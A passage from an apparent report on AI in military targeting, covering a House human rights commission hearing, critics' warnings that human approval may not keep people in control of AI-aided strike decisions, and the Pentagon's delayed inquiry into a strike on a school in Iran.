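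On 16 September 2026, about a month before Bloomberg's account, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing notice covered decision-support systems as well as weapons, so machine planners were within its scope. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir.

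In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports critics' warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Hill and Gerras see the same problem but would respond by developing machines that can decide without people. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Pentagon's present approach was like sprinting with scissors. Existing law holds commanders responsible for strikes, Lyngaas writes, but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

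The Pentagon began the inquiry in March, and officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but in mid-October the Straits Times reported that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. CNN reported that the military also delayed a related review of the intelligence, in a story the Jerusalem Post ran as *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Congress has pressed for the inquiry's findings. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of finishing it, and the Senate's draft has a similar provision. The report could show how long anyone spent checking the school, and whether they looked at anything besides the database.
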